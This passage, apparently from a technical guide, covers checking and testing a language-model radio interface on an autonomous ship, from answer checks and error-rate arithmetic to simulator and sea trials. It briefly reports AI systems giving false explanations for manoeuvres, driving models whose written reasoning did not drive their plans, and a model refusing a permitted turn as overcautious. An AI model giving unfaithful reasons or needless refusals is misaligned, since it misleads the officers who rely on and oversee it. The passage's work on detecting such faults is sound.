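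4. **Match.** It links each claim to a field in the frozen state or to a planned manoeuvre. If it can't find a match, the draft fails.
5. **Test.** It compares each value with the matching data, using a rule for that type of claim. It confirms that the draft contains everything a reply of this kind must include. Then it reads the latest state and repeats the comparison, in case the plan has changed during drafting.
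6. **Send, rephrase or hand over.** A draft that passes goes to speech synthesis. If it fails, the model gets one more attempt, with a note of which claim failed. After a second failure, the interface sends a template if it has a suitable one, and otherwise passes the call to the remote operator.

Splitting a draft answer into separate claims is the hardest step to make reliable. A second language model could list the claims, but it might overlook the same word that the first model got wrong. Conventional software can split the draft more predictably if the drafting model is restricted to a limited vocabulary and sentence structure. The software can then reject any draft containing words it can't assign to a claim. This restriction makes the interface less flexible, which reduces the benefit of using a language model, and even harmless phrases such as "good afternoon" have to be on an approved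 list.

### "What is your intention?"

In the crossing from the first section, suppose the container ship is called Northern Star and the tanker Marta. Both are two nautical miles from the crossing point at 14:05:00, when Marta's officer asks, "Northern Star, what is your intention?" At 14:05:02 the interface freezes the state. Plan 418 is to turn from course 090 to 120 at 14:06:00. Each ship will then be 1.8 nautical miles from the crossing point, so Northern Star will pass 0.66 nautical miles behind Marta (0.366 times 1.8).

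The model drafts this message: "Marta, this is Northern Star. Intention: I will alter course to starboard at 14:06, new course 120, and pass 0.6 miles behind you."

| Claim | Matching data | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marta" and "you" | The track of the ship that called | Same ship throughout | Pass |
| "to starboard" | Turn from 090 to 120 | Exact | Pass |
| "at 14:06" | Start of turn, 14:06:00 | Within 10 seconds | Pass |
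| "new course 120" | Planned course, 120 | Exact | Pass |
| "0.6 miles" | Passing distance to Marta, 0.66 | Within 0.1, and never rounded up | Pass |
| "behind you" | Passing side, behind | Exact | Pass |

The draft was ready at 14:05:05, when the frozen state was three seconds old. The specification allows a maximum of two seconds, so the interface read the latest state, found plan 418 still in force with the same figures, and sent the message.

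Three other drafts show why the matching and testing rules need to be strict.

The answer "I will pass 0.9 miles behind you" contains a real figure from the frozen state, but that figure is the passing distance to a fishing boat, not to the ship being addressed. Software that only looked for 0.9 somewhere in the data would accept the answer. Agyei and colleagues' collision-avoidance system made the same kind of mistake when it reported one ship's distance as another's.

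The answer "I will alter course to starboard and pass behind you" is true but leaves out the time and the distance. The check can detect this omission only if the specification requires both.

The draft answer "I will pass behind you unless you slow down" adds a condition that is not in the plan. The autonomy system may never have tested what it would do if Marta slowed down, so the draft fails the check even though it sounds sensible.

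A clock time also has an advantage over "in one minute", because a relative time becomes less accurate while the message waits for a free channel. The officer and the interface must use the same time zone.

Some planners don't store a manoeuvre in the form the example needs. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) worked with a widely used planner that compares fixed changes of course and speed, follows the best for five seconds, and calculates again. To predict its later choices, they simulated all the ships forward in five-second steps and reran the planner at each step until it first ordered a change. On a ship with this planner, "14:06" would be a forecast of a decision the planner hasn't made yet. The check should therefore require wording such as "I expect to turn at about 14:06", and the officer should treat the answer with more caution.

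### If the plan changes after the answer

At 14:05:40, Northern Star's autonomy system detects a small boat to the south and postpones the turn until 14:08. The interface has kept the claims it sent to Marta, so it can check each one against the new plan, number 419.

The ships will be 1.4 miles from the crossing point at 14:08, which gives a passing distance of 0.51 miles. The officer heard 0.6, and the difference is just within the permitted 0.1. The turn to starboard, the new course and the passing side are still correct, but the time is wrong by two minutes, and an officer who sees no turn at 14:06 may conclude that the ship isn't going to turn. The interface therefore calls, "Marta, this is Northern Star. Correction: I will alter course to starboard at 14:08 and pass 0.5 miles behind you." It repeats the whole intention because a correction that mentioned only the time wouldn't help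 an officer who had forgotten the rest.

The correction also has to pass the answer check. The interface then waits for a readback. If none comes within ten seconds, it repeats the message and alerts the remote operator. Until the officer confirms, the planner should plan as if Marta's crew still expects a turn at 14:06, and keep available a manoeuvre that is safe if they act on that belief.

A planner that recalculates every five seconds could finish one or two new plans while the interface is still speaking. If those plans kept switching between a turn and a reduction in speed, the interface would fill the channel with corrections. The planner in Jose and colleagues' study discourages such switching. It gives each possible manoeuvre a penalty score and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Two of the score's seven terms penalise changes from the previous course and speed. A developer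 could add an eighth term for departing from a plan the ship has already announced. That term must remain small compared with the penalty for a collision, or the planner might keep to the announced plan at the expense of safety.

### Agreement with the autonomy system is not truth

An answer can match the autonomy system's data and still be false, because the answer check does not verify that data against the actual situation at sea. Suppose Northern Star's tracking software puts Marta's speed at 12 knots when it is really 10. The planner predicts a passing distance of 0.66 miles, the interface announces 0.6, and the check passes it. If Marta stays at 10 knots, the real distance will be 0.51 miles. If the software has missed a barge that Marta is towing, a manoeuvre announced as "I will pass behind you" could take Northern Star across the towline.

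Zheng and colleagues want developers to treat a machine's model of its surroundings as a boundary at which to run checks, not as "unquestionable ground truth". Noise and gaps in the sensor data carry over into the model, so a distance that looks exact in the database may come from a rough estimate. An interface could report that uncertainty, for example by announcing "at least 0.4 miles" when the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.8. It can also compare independent sources. If radar and AIS disagree about a vessel's speed, it should reject any figure that depends on that speed.

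The caller can also provide information that the sensors may have missed. If an officer replies "I have a tow", the interface should pass that to the planner before repeating the intended action.

Software can also compare a ship's radio messages with its movement. *Active Maritime Copilot for Ambiguity and Risk-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes an assistant that does this for other vessels, such as one that maintains its speed after its operator promises to give way. The assistant shows a green "verified" state by default and changes to a yellow "ambiguous" state when the messages and movement conflict. It then displays the evidence and asks a human supervisor to clarify. A preliminary test in a two-dimensional simulation (N = 13) gave initial evidence that the assistant may reduce mental workload and help people trust the system to the right degree. The researchers say this needs further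 investigation. The test was also too small to show how often the assistant would miss a false promise.

"Verified" is a risky label for a statement about the future. At 14:05:30, Northern Star is still heading east, as it would be whether or not it was going to turn at 14:06. Its movement can't confirm the promised turn until after 14:06, so a third label, such as "not yet testable", would be more accurate.

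Northern Star could apply the same comparison to itself. If it has announced a turn for 14:06 and its compass still reads 090 at 14:06:30, something has gone wrong, perhaps in the steering gear. The answer check would miss this because the plan still matches the announcement, but comparing the announcement with the compass would reveal the fault in time for the interface to warn Marta.

### How many wrong answers get through

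If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *c* is the share of those that the check catches, then:

Residual error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose 2 percent of drafts are wrong and the check catches 95 percent of those. The error rate after the check is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. A ship that takes 20 calls a day would then give a caller a wrong answer about once every 50 days, and a fleet of 100 such ships would give about two wrong answers a day.

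The check will also reject some correct drafts. If it rejects 3 percent of them, and every rejected draft leads to a handover, the daily handovers are:

- wrong drafts: 20 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.38
- correct drafts: 20 × 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.59

This makes about one handover a day, and in most of them the interface had the right answer. A stricter check might catch 99 percent of wrong drafts but reject 15 percent of correct ones. A wrong answer would then get through only once in 250 days, but the ship would hand over 3.3 calls a day. A remote operator with six ships would receive about 20 calls a day instead of 6.

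Letting the model rephrase a rejected draft reduces handovers but creates another chance for a wrong answer to pass the check. A question that produced one wrong draft is probably difficult. If half of the second attempts at such questions are also wrong, and the check again misses 5 percent, the share of calls that end in a wrong answer rises from 0.1 to about 0.15 percent, or one such call every 33 days.

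All these figures are based on the assumption that the check is equally likely to catch any wrong draft. But some errors affect both the model and the check. If speech recognition mistakes "Marta" for "Martha", another ship nearby, the model drafts an answer about Martha and the check compares it with Martha's data. If someone has entered a distance in kilometres in a field meant for nautical miles, both will use the wrong figure. In the Scottish trials, checking MIRIAM's answers against its own database would not have caught the format problem with the vehicle's position.

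A developer might measure the 95 percent by planting errors in correct drafts, such as changing 120 to 210. That test does not cover errors in shared data. Suppose a quarter of the wrong drafts, or 0.5 percent of all drafts, come from a source that the checker shares, and the check catches none of them. The other wrong drafts make up 1.5 percent of all drafts. The check still catches 95 percent of these, missing 0.075 percent of all drafts. The residual error rate is then 0.575 percent, or one wrong answer every nine days instead of every 50.

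The one-quarter share is invented, and the figure for a real interface would have to come from examining its mistakes. But the calculation shows that effort is best spent on reducing shared errors. Raising the catch rate for planted errors from 95 to 100 percent would only reduce the residual rate from 0.575 to 0.5 percent, while halving the shared errors would reduce it to about 0.33 percent.

Zheng and colleagues recommend independent checks on a model's output wherever engineers can define correctness precisely. An independent answer check reads data directly from the autonomy system instead of from the text prepared for the language model. It also works out separately which ship is calling, for example from the direction of the radio signal. A second language model is a less independent checker than it seems, particularly if both were trained on similar text. Even a fully separate checker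 would depend on the autonomy system's sensors.

### Why the ship is turning

Answers to "Why are you turning?" are harder to check than answers to "When will you turn?" because the plan has a field for the time of the turn but usually not for the reason. The NTNU prototype's false explanation that its ship was turning to avoid a collision could pass the answer check. The ship was turning and there was a danger of collision, but that danger wasn't the reason for the turn.

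A wrong reason can mislead an officer about what the ship will do next. If Northern Star says it is turning because of Marta, the officer may expect it to return to its old course once the ships are clear. But if the turn was already part of the route, Northern Star will not return to that course.

MIRIAM's later version answered "why" and "why not" questions using a model of the vehicles' behaviour. According to Robb and colleagues, the team built the model from an expert's spoken explanations of what the vehicles were doing in videos of missions. The method works for any kind of autonomy system, including a neural network whose workings nobody can interpret. However, the reasons it gives are an expert's interpretation of the behaviour from outside. They will often be right and can help operators learn what to expect, but nothing guarantees that they match the calculation that made a vehicle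 turn on a particular occasion.

Jose and colleagues take the reason for a manoeuvre from the planner's own scores. The planner scores each option on criteria such as collision risk, compliance with the regulations and change of course, then chooses the option with the lowest total. Their method compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, such as keeping to the original route or turning the other way. It finds the score on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative by the most, and puts the matching measurement into a sentence template. The scores below are invented to show how this would work for Northern Star.

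| Cost | Turn 30 degrees to starboard | Keep course and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 40 |
| Breach of the collision regulations | 0 | 10 |
| Departure from planned course | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **50** |

The turn's largest advantage is in collision risk, which the method expresses as a passing distance. The answer would be something like "I am turning to pass 0.66 miles from you. On my present course the distance would be zero." This is much better than a plausible guess because it comes from the figures used to choose the turn.

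Collision risk may still not be the whole reason for the turn. Without it, the turn has a penalty of 6 and keeping course has a penalty of 10, so the planner would have turned anyway to comply with the regulations. An officer could wrongly conclude that the ship would not turn for a more distant vessel. The method also works only for alternatives that the planner scored. If the planner never considered stopping, the method cannot explain why the ship doesn't stop.

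Four experienced officers tried the explanations while supervising a simulated vessel. They watched four encounters on video, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system's reasoning but were less certain that they had enough information to decide. Some found the explanations unnecessary in simple encounters, where they could see the planned track. In one encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of the four officers declined the manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on one that departed from the regulations. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and the simulation gave the planner perfect knowledge of the other vessels' positions. The officers also had a screen, whereas an outside caller would only hear a sentence.

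Explanations are less trustworthy when a neural network produces both the words and the manoeuvre. Several recent driving systems write out their reasoning before they plan a path, but the reasoning may not have led to the path even though it comes first. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply. The researchers propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan.

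Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models what was influencing a car in real traffic scenes. A green light might be the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian at the kerb might matter if she steps out, and a parked van might not matter. About five in six questions were yes-or-no and the rest had four options, so guessing would score roughly 46 percent. The best model scored 70.6 percent, and four did worse than chance. The researchers found no statistical link between how well a model answered and how well it adjusted its path when the scene changed. With 13 models at most, only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been statistically significant, so a moderate link could exist. Even so, good performance on either task is poor evidence that a model will do well on the other.

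These were driving models, and most ship planners don't work this way yet. CORALL comes closest, since its language model returns a manoeuvre with a short explanation. That explanation might influence the ship's turn as little as the driving models' reasoning influenced their paths.

Chembu and colleagues count something as an active influence if removing it would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. This definition suggests a way to check "why" answers. If Northern Star's interface drafts "I am turning because of you" to Marta, it could rerun the planner with Marta deleted from the traffic picture. If Northern Star would still turn, the draft is false or incomplete and the interface must not send it. This test would have caught the NTNU prototype's false explanation if there had been a planner to rerun. A planner that recalculates every five seconds should have time for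 an extra run before a 20-second deadline.

The test can fail when two causes are each sufficient. If Marta and a ferry behind her would each have made Northern Star turn, deleting either one changes nothing, and the test would suggest that neither was the reason. The interface would also have to try deleting both together, and the number of combinations grows quickly in heavy traffic. If the interface runs out of time, it can report the manoeuvre without a reason and offer to call back.

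## Testing the interface in software, simulators and live trials

The residual error rates calculated so far use invented figures for how often the language model is wrong and how often the answer check catches its errors. A developer has to measure both rates and then find out what officers do with the answers, and no single kind of test covers all of this.

| Setting | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
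|---|---|---|
| Recorded questions | Whether the interface answers correctly when real people ask over real radio | What a caller would have said next after hearing a different answer |
| Generated variations | How often answers fail across a stated mix of wordings, voices and situations | Whether that mix resembles real traffic |
| Closed-loop simulation, in which each answer affects what the ships do next | Whether answers, plans and manoeuvres stay consistent during an encounter | How real officers understand the answers and react |
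| Simulator trials with professionals | What officers understand, check and do | Rare failures, because each trial takes up an expert's time |
| Supervised trials in traffic | Problems that nobody thought to put in the simulator | Low failure rates, because calls arrive slowly |

Recordings are best for testing single questions, because the officer's second question in a recorded conversation follows from a human's answer to the first. If the interface answers the first question differently, the rest of the recording no longer fits.

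### Building the test set

Each test needs a frozen state of the ship and the traffic around it, a spoken question, and a list of facts that the answer must contain. Writing the list by hand is slow, but software can produce it if it chooses the situation first. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that answer questions about driving scenes. A program chose the contents of each scene, such as a barrier ahead in heavy rain, and a simulator rendered the scene as a picture. The chosen contents also determined the right answer, so nobody had to label the pictures. A program for ships could choose positions, speeds and a plan, calculate the passing distance, and then generate the call.

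The test set should vary everything that might cause a failure. A modest version might look like this.

| What varies | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | Question about the plan, request, instruction, question outside the operating domain | 4 |
| Traffic | Crossing, head-on, overtaking, several ships at once, narrow channel, vessel without AIS | 6 |
| Accent | Five groups chosen from the crews that use the area | 5 |
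| Noise | Clear, engine noise, static, first word cut off | 4 |
| Wording | Standard phrases, plain, casual, learner's English, long-winded | 5 |
| Data | Complete, out of date, missing | 3 |
| Plan | Unchanged, changes before the answer, changes after it | 3 |

These values give 21,600 combinations. Software can run them all with synthetic voices, but recording that many calls with real speakers would be impractical. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, such as static and a vessel without AIS, at least once. This is an efficient way to find faults that appear only when two things go wrong together. But testers can't use the results to estimate how often the interface will fail in service, because rare combinations count as much as common ones. For that, they have to draw tests at random in the proportions expected at sea.

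The right answer depends on how much information the interface has. *Are LLMs Ready for COLREGs?* tests ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude as navigators in five situations with several vessels, using minimal, moderate or detailed descriptions of each situation. In a similar test of a conversational interface, the interface should give a passing distance when the description is detailed and report that the distance is unavailable when the description is minimal. A scoring rule that gave credit for any confident answer would favour an interface that makes up figures.

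When a test includes a change of plan, testers need to score the whole exchange. In the example where Northern Star postponed its turn from 14:06 to 14:08, the first answer to Marta was correct, but the interface passes only if it also sends the new figures to the right ship in time.

A language model can write many of the wordings, but it may change the meaning. For example, it might shorten "Will you pass astern of me?" to "Will you pass me?", which is a different question. People therefore need to review a sample of the model's wordings. The developer should also keep part of the test set hidden from the engineers who tune the interface, because they may otherwise correct its answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying faults.

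### Same facts in other words, and one changed fact

In a paraphrase test, the situation stays the same and the wording changes. At 14:05, Marta's officer could say any of the following:

- "Northern Star, what is your intention?"
- "Northern Star, Marta. You going round the back of me or what?"
- "Northern Star, this is Marta. Please, you turn now or you keep course?"
- "Marta to Northern Star. I have you on my port side. Advise your intended manoeuvre."

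Each reply must say that Northern Star will turn to starboard at 14:06, steer 120 and pass 0.6 miles behind Marta. The wording may differ, so the scoring software compares the facts. If any reply contains a wrong fact, the whole group fails. The software must also compare every reply with the plan, because an interface could give the same false answer four times.

In a paired test, the wording stays the same and one fact changes. Suppose shallow water to the south has forced Northern Star to plan a 30-degree turn to port instead, still at 14:06. The geometry is symmetrical, so Northern Star would again pass 0.66 miles from Marta, but ahead of her. The correct reply gives the same time and distance but a different turn, course and passing side. A model biased toward starboard turns could fail this test, and a scoring program that compared only times and distances would not detect the failure.

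Some pairs of prompts should produce the same answer. If the developer changes only Northern Star's destination, the reply about the crossing should contain the same facts. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a bias test in which two prompts differ only in an engineer's gender, and the model fails if its responses differ in meaning.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the interface gives a wrong answer with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

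(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

| Trials, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time for one ship with 20 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.5 days |
| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 41 years |

Only testing in software can complete the 300,000 trials in the last row in reasonable time. If each trial is a single question that takes five seconds, they would take about 17 days on one computer, or less on several. If each trial is a full ten-minute encounter in real time, one computer would need nearly six years.

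Developers should plan for failures during trials even if the interface is good. An interface with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than the 0.1 percent target, has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4,750 trials to support the 0.1 percent target.

The developer must choose between these plans before testing starts. Extending a 3,000-trial plan to 4,750 only after seeing a failure gives the interface two chances to pass. An interface that fails exactly 0.1 percent of the time would then pass about 8 percent of the time instead of 5. If engineers repair the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

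The formula also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose a developer runs 600 conversations with five answers each and finds no errors. It is safer to count these as 600 trials than as 3,000, because if the interface mistakes Marta for Martha in its first answer, the other four will probably be wrong too. Six hundred clean conversations support a claim that at most 0.5 percent of conversations contain a wrong answer. The same problem arises when a developer asks about 100 traffic situations in 30 wordings each, because a fault in one situation's data can make all 30 answers wrong.

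The mix of test calls can make an even larger difference. Suppose the interface never fails in open water but fails in 2 percent of calls in crowded water. If one test call in 20 comes from crowded water, the measured failure rate will be about 0.1 percent. In a port approach where half the calls come from crowded water, the rate will be 1 percent. The developer can avoid this error by reporting a separate bound for each condition, but then needs 3,000 crowded-water calls without a failure to support a bound of 0.1 percent there.
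Developers can use logs of real calls to estimate the proportion from each condition, but the proportions may change after release. Callers who learn that a ship is automated may speak to it differently, and some may test it with absurd orders.

### What Lumos can certify

Lumos is a programming language for writing statistical tests of this kind. The programmer specifies how to generate random prompts, what counts as a good response, how many samples to take and the required confidence level. Lumos runs the samples and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of a good response over that mix of prompts. For yes-or-no results, it can use the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation that also works when some trials fail. If none of *n* trials fail, the method's standard two-sided 95 percent interval has an upper bound of about 3.7/*n* on the failure rate. This is higher than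 3/*n* because the interval allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at each end.

Chaudhary and colleagues treat a three-question conversation as one sample, which succeeds only if all three responses are safe. In another version, each later question depends on the model's previous response. A test program for marine radio could do the same by having a simulated officer repeat a question after a vague answer.

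Their driving tests show how much the results depend on the scoring. They showed simulated scenes to two small vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, with 200 samples per test. One question was "Is a right turn possible?", and the right answer was always yes. The certified range for correct answers from Qwen2-VL was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather, but 3 to 10 percent in heavy rain. Software marked each reply by matching its text, and one reply it marked as a failure advised against turning because visibility was poor. The researchers call the model overly cautious in that case, although their summary calls its responses in rain unsafe. On a ship, the scoring should separate false statements from unnecessary refusals, because they do different kinds of harm.

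A model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent on that question. The question of whether the car had to stop was harder to pass by always giving the same answer, because the correct answer depended on whether there was a barrier. Another model, Llava, answered it correctly in only 19 to 30 percent of clear-weather cases, below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

The calculated ranges hold only under certain assumptions:

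1. The runs are independent, and every prompt comes from the same stated distribution.
2. The tools used in the test keep no memory between runs and don't change during the test. An interface that records what it has told each caller must therefore start each run with an empty record. By the same reasoning, the language model's supplier must not update it halfway through.
3. The judge that marks the responses is accurate. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this. If a judge notices only half of all wrong answers, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a failure rate of 0.2 percent instead of 0.1.

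The settings that control the model's choice of words also matter. In one set of tests, the researchers checked whether Qwen-3 would keep an email address private when prompts pressed it to reveal one. With one response per prompt at the default settings, the range for keeping it private was 94 to 99 percent. With a method that covers every response the model could generate, the ranges averaged 52 to 76 percent. The developer of a ship's interface should therefore test with the settings it will use in service, and test again if those settings change.

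### Simulating the whole encounter

Several marine studies of language models concern navigation, not conversation with other ships. *COLREG 3* (Sanchez Heres, Weber and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explores whether models such as GPT-4 could help crews recognise and resolve complex traffic situations. An earlier Chalmers project, COLREG 2, prompted the study by finding severe limitations in conventional algorithms for the same task. Such research can help a developer decide whether to use a language model in planning, but it can't establish that spoken answers are true, as the wrong distances in CORALL's explanations showed.

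To test answers and manoeuvres together, a developer can connect the interface and the autonomy system to a simulation with other ships. Simulated officers on those ships hear the answers and steer accordingly. Some might believe an answer at once, some might wait to see the turn, and some might mishear a number. The developer can run each encounter twice from the same starting point, once with conversation and once with the radio silent. If the ships pass closer together in the run with conversation, the conversation is doing harm, even if every answer was true. A language model could play the officers, but it may understand another model's phrasing more easily than a tired human would.

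The simulator itself needs testing. Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a simulator of British airspace, which it calls a digital twin, to train and test AI air traffic controllers. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the project would have to prove about the simulator before anyone relied on the results. The paper defines accuracy as how closely the simulator matches recorded data, and fidelity as how realistically it represents the airspace. Fidelity includes completeness, level of detail and plausibility.

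These ideas apply quite directly to ships. A marine simulator is incomplete if it leaves out yachts that don't carry AIS. If its radio never cuts off the first word of a call, it lacks detail that matters for speech recognition. If its tankers can halve their speed instantly, they move implausibly, and the passing distances it produces will be wrong.

The Bluebird simulator can replay recorded traffic or predict where aircraft will go. Testing a conversation requires prediction, because replayed traffic can't respond to messages. Bluebird gives some predictions as a range of possible paths, and one measure of their accuracy is how often the range includes the real path. If a marine simulator's ranges were meant to contain 90 percent of real tracks but contained only 70 percent, its ships would be too predictable, which would make the tests too easy.

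Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that their simulator is good enough for its intended uses. They describe their framework as a map of the evidence still needed. The simulator covers the high-altitude sectors controlled from the London Area Control Centre in more detail than the busy airspace below. Good results from the upper sectors would therefore be weak evidence of how well an AI controller would perform lower down. The team also plans a live shadow trial, which would reveal differences between the simulator and real traffic.

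### Measuring what officers understand and do

Trials with professional officers can replace the simulated listeners with real ones. Each officer should face the same kinds of encounter under several conditions, such as with the interface, with a human officer on the radio, and with no conversation. The order of the conditions should vary between officers so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

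| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Correct understanding of the plan | Pause the simulator after the answer, hide the displays, and ask which way the ship will turn, when, and on which side it will pass. Score the reply against the plan |
| Manoeuvre chosen | Record course and speed, and the passing distance that results |
| Time taken | Measure from the start of the call to the officer's decision, and note how much time was left before the closest approach |
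| Workload | Use a standard questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, and count other calls or vessels that the officer missed |
| Reliance | Include some wrong answers, and record how often the officer follows right and wrong ones |

A small trial gives only a rough estimate of how many officers understand a message. The specification for ambiguous messages required 19 of 20 officers to describe the manoeuvre correctly. With that result, the true share who understand the message could be as low as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To support a claim that at least 95 percent understand it, at the same confidence, the developer would need 59 officers in a row to describe the manoeuvre correctly.

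The developer should report response time together with the manoeuvre, because a faster response is not always safer. An officer who acts on a false answer within five seconds makes the wrong manoeuvre, whereas one who spends another 20 seconds checking the radar may avoid the collision.

Trust questionnaires don't measure reliance, meaning how often officers follow an interface's right and wrong answers. Suppose officers follow 95 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones from one interface. They follow 85 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones from a second interface, which gives shorter answers and displays its uncertainty. The officers would probably say they trust the first interface more. If each gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, officers follow 9 wrong answers from the first interface and 2 from the second. They also disregard about 50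 right answers from the first and 150 from the second. The second is safer if an officer who disregards an answer only slows down, but not if slowing down in a narrow channel causes trouble for the ships behind.

Satisfaction scores and the trust surveys in the NTNU simulator comparison share a weakness, because an interface can please its users just by answering quickly and politely.

Wrong answers must be rare in the trial, because officers who hear many of them will start to check every answer. But the rarer they are, the more encounters it takes to measure how often officers follow them. If 40 officers each complete ten encounters and one encounter in 20 contains a wrong answer, the trial produces 20 wrong answers. If officers follow 10 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong answers followed runs from 27 to 73 percent. The researchers should plant wrong answers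 only in a simulator, and tell participants about them afterwards.

DIALOG, a European air traffic control project running from September 2024 to February 2027, includes such measures in its validation plan. The project is developing an assistant that uses controllers' requests, workload and gaze to work out what they need. According to SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic management research, the project aims to recognise 80 percent of controllers' requests and will monitor workload and attention in real time. The final validation will cover efficiency, user acceptance and reductions in workload. The 80 percent target may suit an assistant that a controller can ignore, but on marine radio, missing one request in five would send a steady stream of calls to the remote operator. SESAR JU's description of the plan includes no measure of whether controllers follow wrong suggestions,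 so the assistant could do well on acceptance and workload while sometimes misleading its users.

### Trials at sea

The most relevant live trials are Marine AI's, funded by the UK Defence and Security Accelerator. Its test vessel is the Oceanus12, an uncrewed surface vessel made by ZeroUSV. RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* reports that the Oceanus12 will talk to the Royal Navy's experimental ship Patrick Blackett and to Excalibur, an extra-large uncrewed submarine. SWZ Maritime adds that master mariners, who hold the highest qualification for commanding merchant ships, will assess the responses, and that a formal evaluation report will follow. As of early October 2026, neither the company nor its funder appears to have published that report or any other results.

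Master mariners can judge whether a reply is clear, suitable and in keeping with normal practice, but they need the plan in force at the time and the track the vessel then followed to judge whether it is true. If two of them mark each reply separately, the report can show how often they disagree. The choice of partners limits what the trials can show, because Patrick Blackett's crew may know they are taking part in a test, and Excalibur has no officer on a bridge who could misunderstand an answer.

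Marine AI has used a more objective score in a related project with the UK Hydrographic Office. Baird Maritime's *UK Hydrographic Office launches project to enable autonomous craft* reports that the project aimed to have a language model read sailing directions and radio navigation warnings, with a live demonstration off Plymouth planned for spring 2026. An Arabic newspaper article by الأمين, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يقتحم عالم الملاحة البحرية*, reports that the tests compare the model's coordinates, labels and times with reference data. It also notes that an ordinary language model may take the place name "Rock Point" to mean an actual rock, an error that any marine test set should cover. The same method would work for spoken replies, with the vessel's plan as the reference.

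Independent assessors can strengthen a live trial. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation* describes how Lloyd's Register, a ship classification society, placed an assessor on a container ship for an 828-mile voyage in the Mediterranean and Adriatic to evaluate a camera system that detects other vessels. The assessment combined crew feedback with measures of precision, the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall, the share of real objects that the system reports. Similar measures would suit an interface listening to an open channel. The interface in the earlier example, which answered about as many calls for other ships as for its own, would have a precision of only about 50 percent even if its recall were 100 percent.

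Collisions are too rare to serve as the outcome of a live trial, but close encounters happen more often. MarineLink's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of of AI* (2026) describes a study by Orca AI and the marine insurer NorthStandard of Orca AI's navigation system on 139 vessels. The number of serious close encounters, defined partly by the closest point of approach and the time left before it, fell by 52 percent between the first three months after installation and months 10 to 12. Changes in season, routes or crew experience could explain some of the fall, and the article mentions no comparison with similar ships that lacked the system. A trial of a conversational interface should include similar ships without the interface.

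During supervised trials, a human may stop a wrong answer before it is broadcast. This protects the other ship, but the broadcast replies then reflect the combined performance of the interface and the supervisor. The developer should record every draft, including those the supervisor stopped, so that the interface's faults can be seen. Shadow operation can supply more drafts.

### Repeating the tests after a software change

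A change to the autonomy system can make an answer wrong even if the language model hasn't changed. In *COLREG 2*, Weber, Sanchez Heres and Sjöblom simulated a collision-avoidance algorithm and found that changing the values of a few inputs led to different actions. They warn that autonomous ships may be hard to predict in traffic. After a change to its planner, Northern Star might slow down where it used to turn. A test set with stored answers would then mark "I will reduce speed" as wrong and "I will alter course to starboard" as right. The developer therefore has to run the new planner and recalculate the correct answers before testing the interface.

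Comparing the total number of errors before and after a change can hide new faults. Suppose the old version gave 3 wrong answers to 3,000 questions and the new version also gives 3. If they are different questions, the update has repaired three faults and introduced three others, one of which might be about which side to pass on. The developer should compare the versions question by question. Some language models also vary their answers from one run to the next, so each question needs several runs with each version before a difference is good evidence that the update caused it.

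How much retesting is needed can depend on the change. For a new fixed sentence, it may be enough to test every message that uses it. A new speech recogniser requires fresh tests with accents and noise, and the developer then has to run its errors through the rest of the interface to see what reaches the caller. A new language model can change any answer, so the developer needs a new random sample as large as the original one to support the same failure rate. The old questions would still reveal faults that have returned, but they cannot replace the new sample because engineers have had time to tune the interface to those questions. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the contract should fix its version, because an unannounced update would leave the ship using an untested model.

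## Building the assurance case and obtaining approval

Even after thousands of successful trials, the developer has to explain how the results support a claim about safety, and the authority has to judge whether they do, before a ship may use the interface. Suppose Northern Star's developer claims that, within its operating domain, the interface does not materially raise the risk of collision.

### Making the claim precise

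A cautious first operating domain might cover questions about the ship's own plan, in English, in one stretch of coastal water, with visibility above two miles and at least six minutes left before the closest approach. Requests and instructions would go to the remote operator. The developer can exclude fog or a difficult channel in this way, but anyone in range may still call, with any accent and any radio, so the interface has to recognise the calls it can't handle.

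The claim also needs a fair comparison, which is the same ship with the remote operator handling every call. That comparison should include the calls that an operator with six ships answers late or misses. An interface that is occasionally wrong could still lower the risk if calls would otherwise often go unanswered. A developer who counts that benefit needs evidence for it as good as the evidence about harm.

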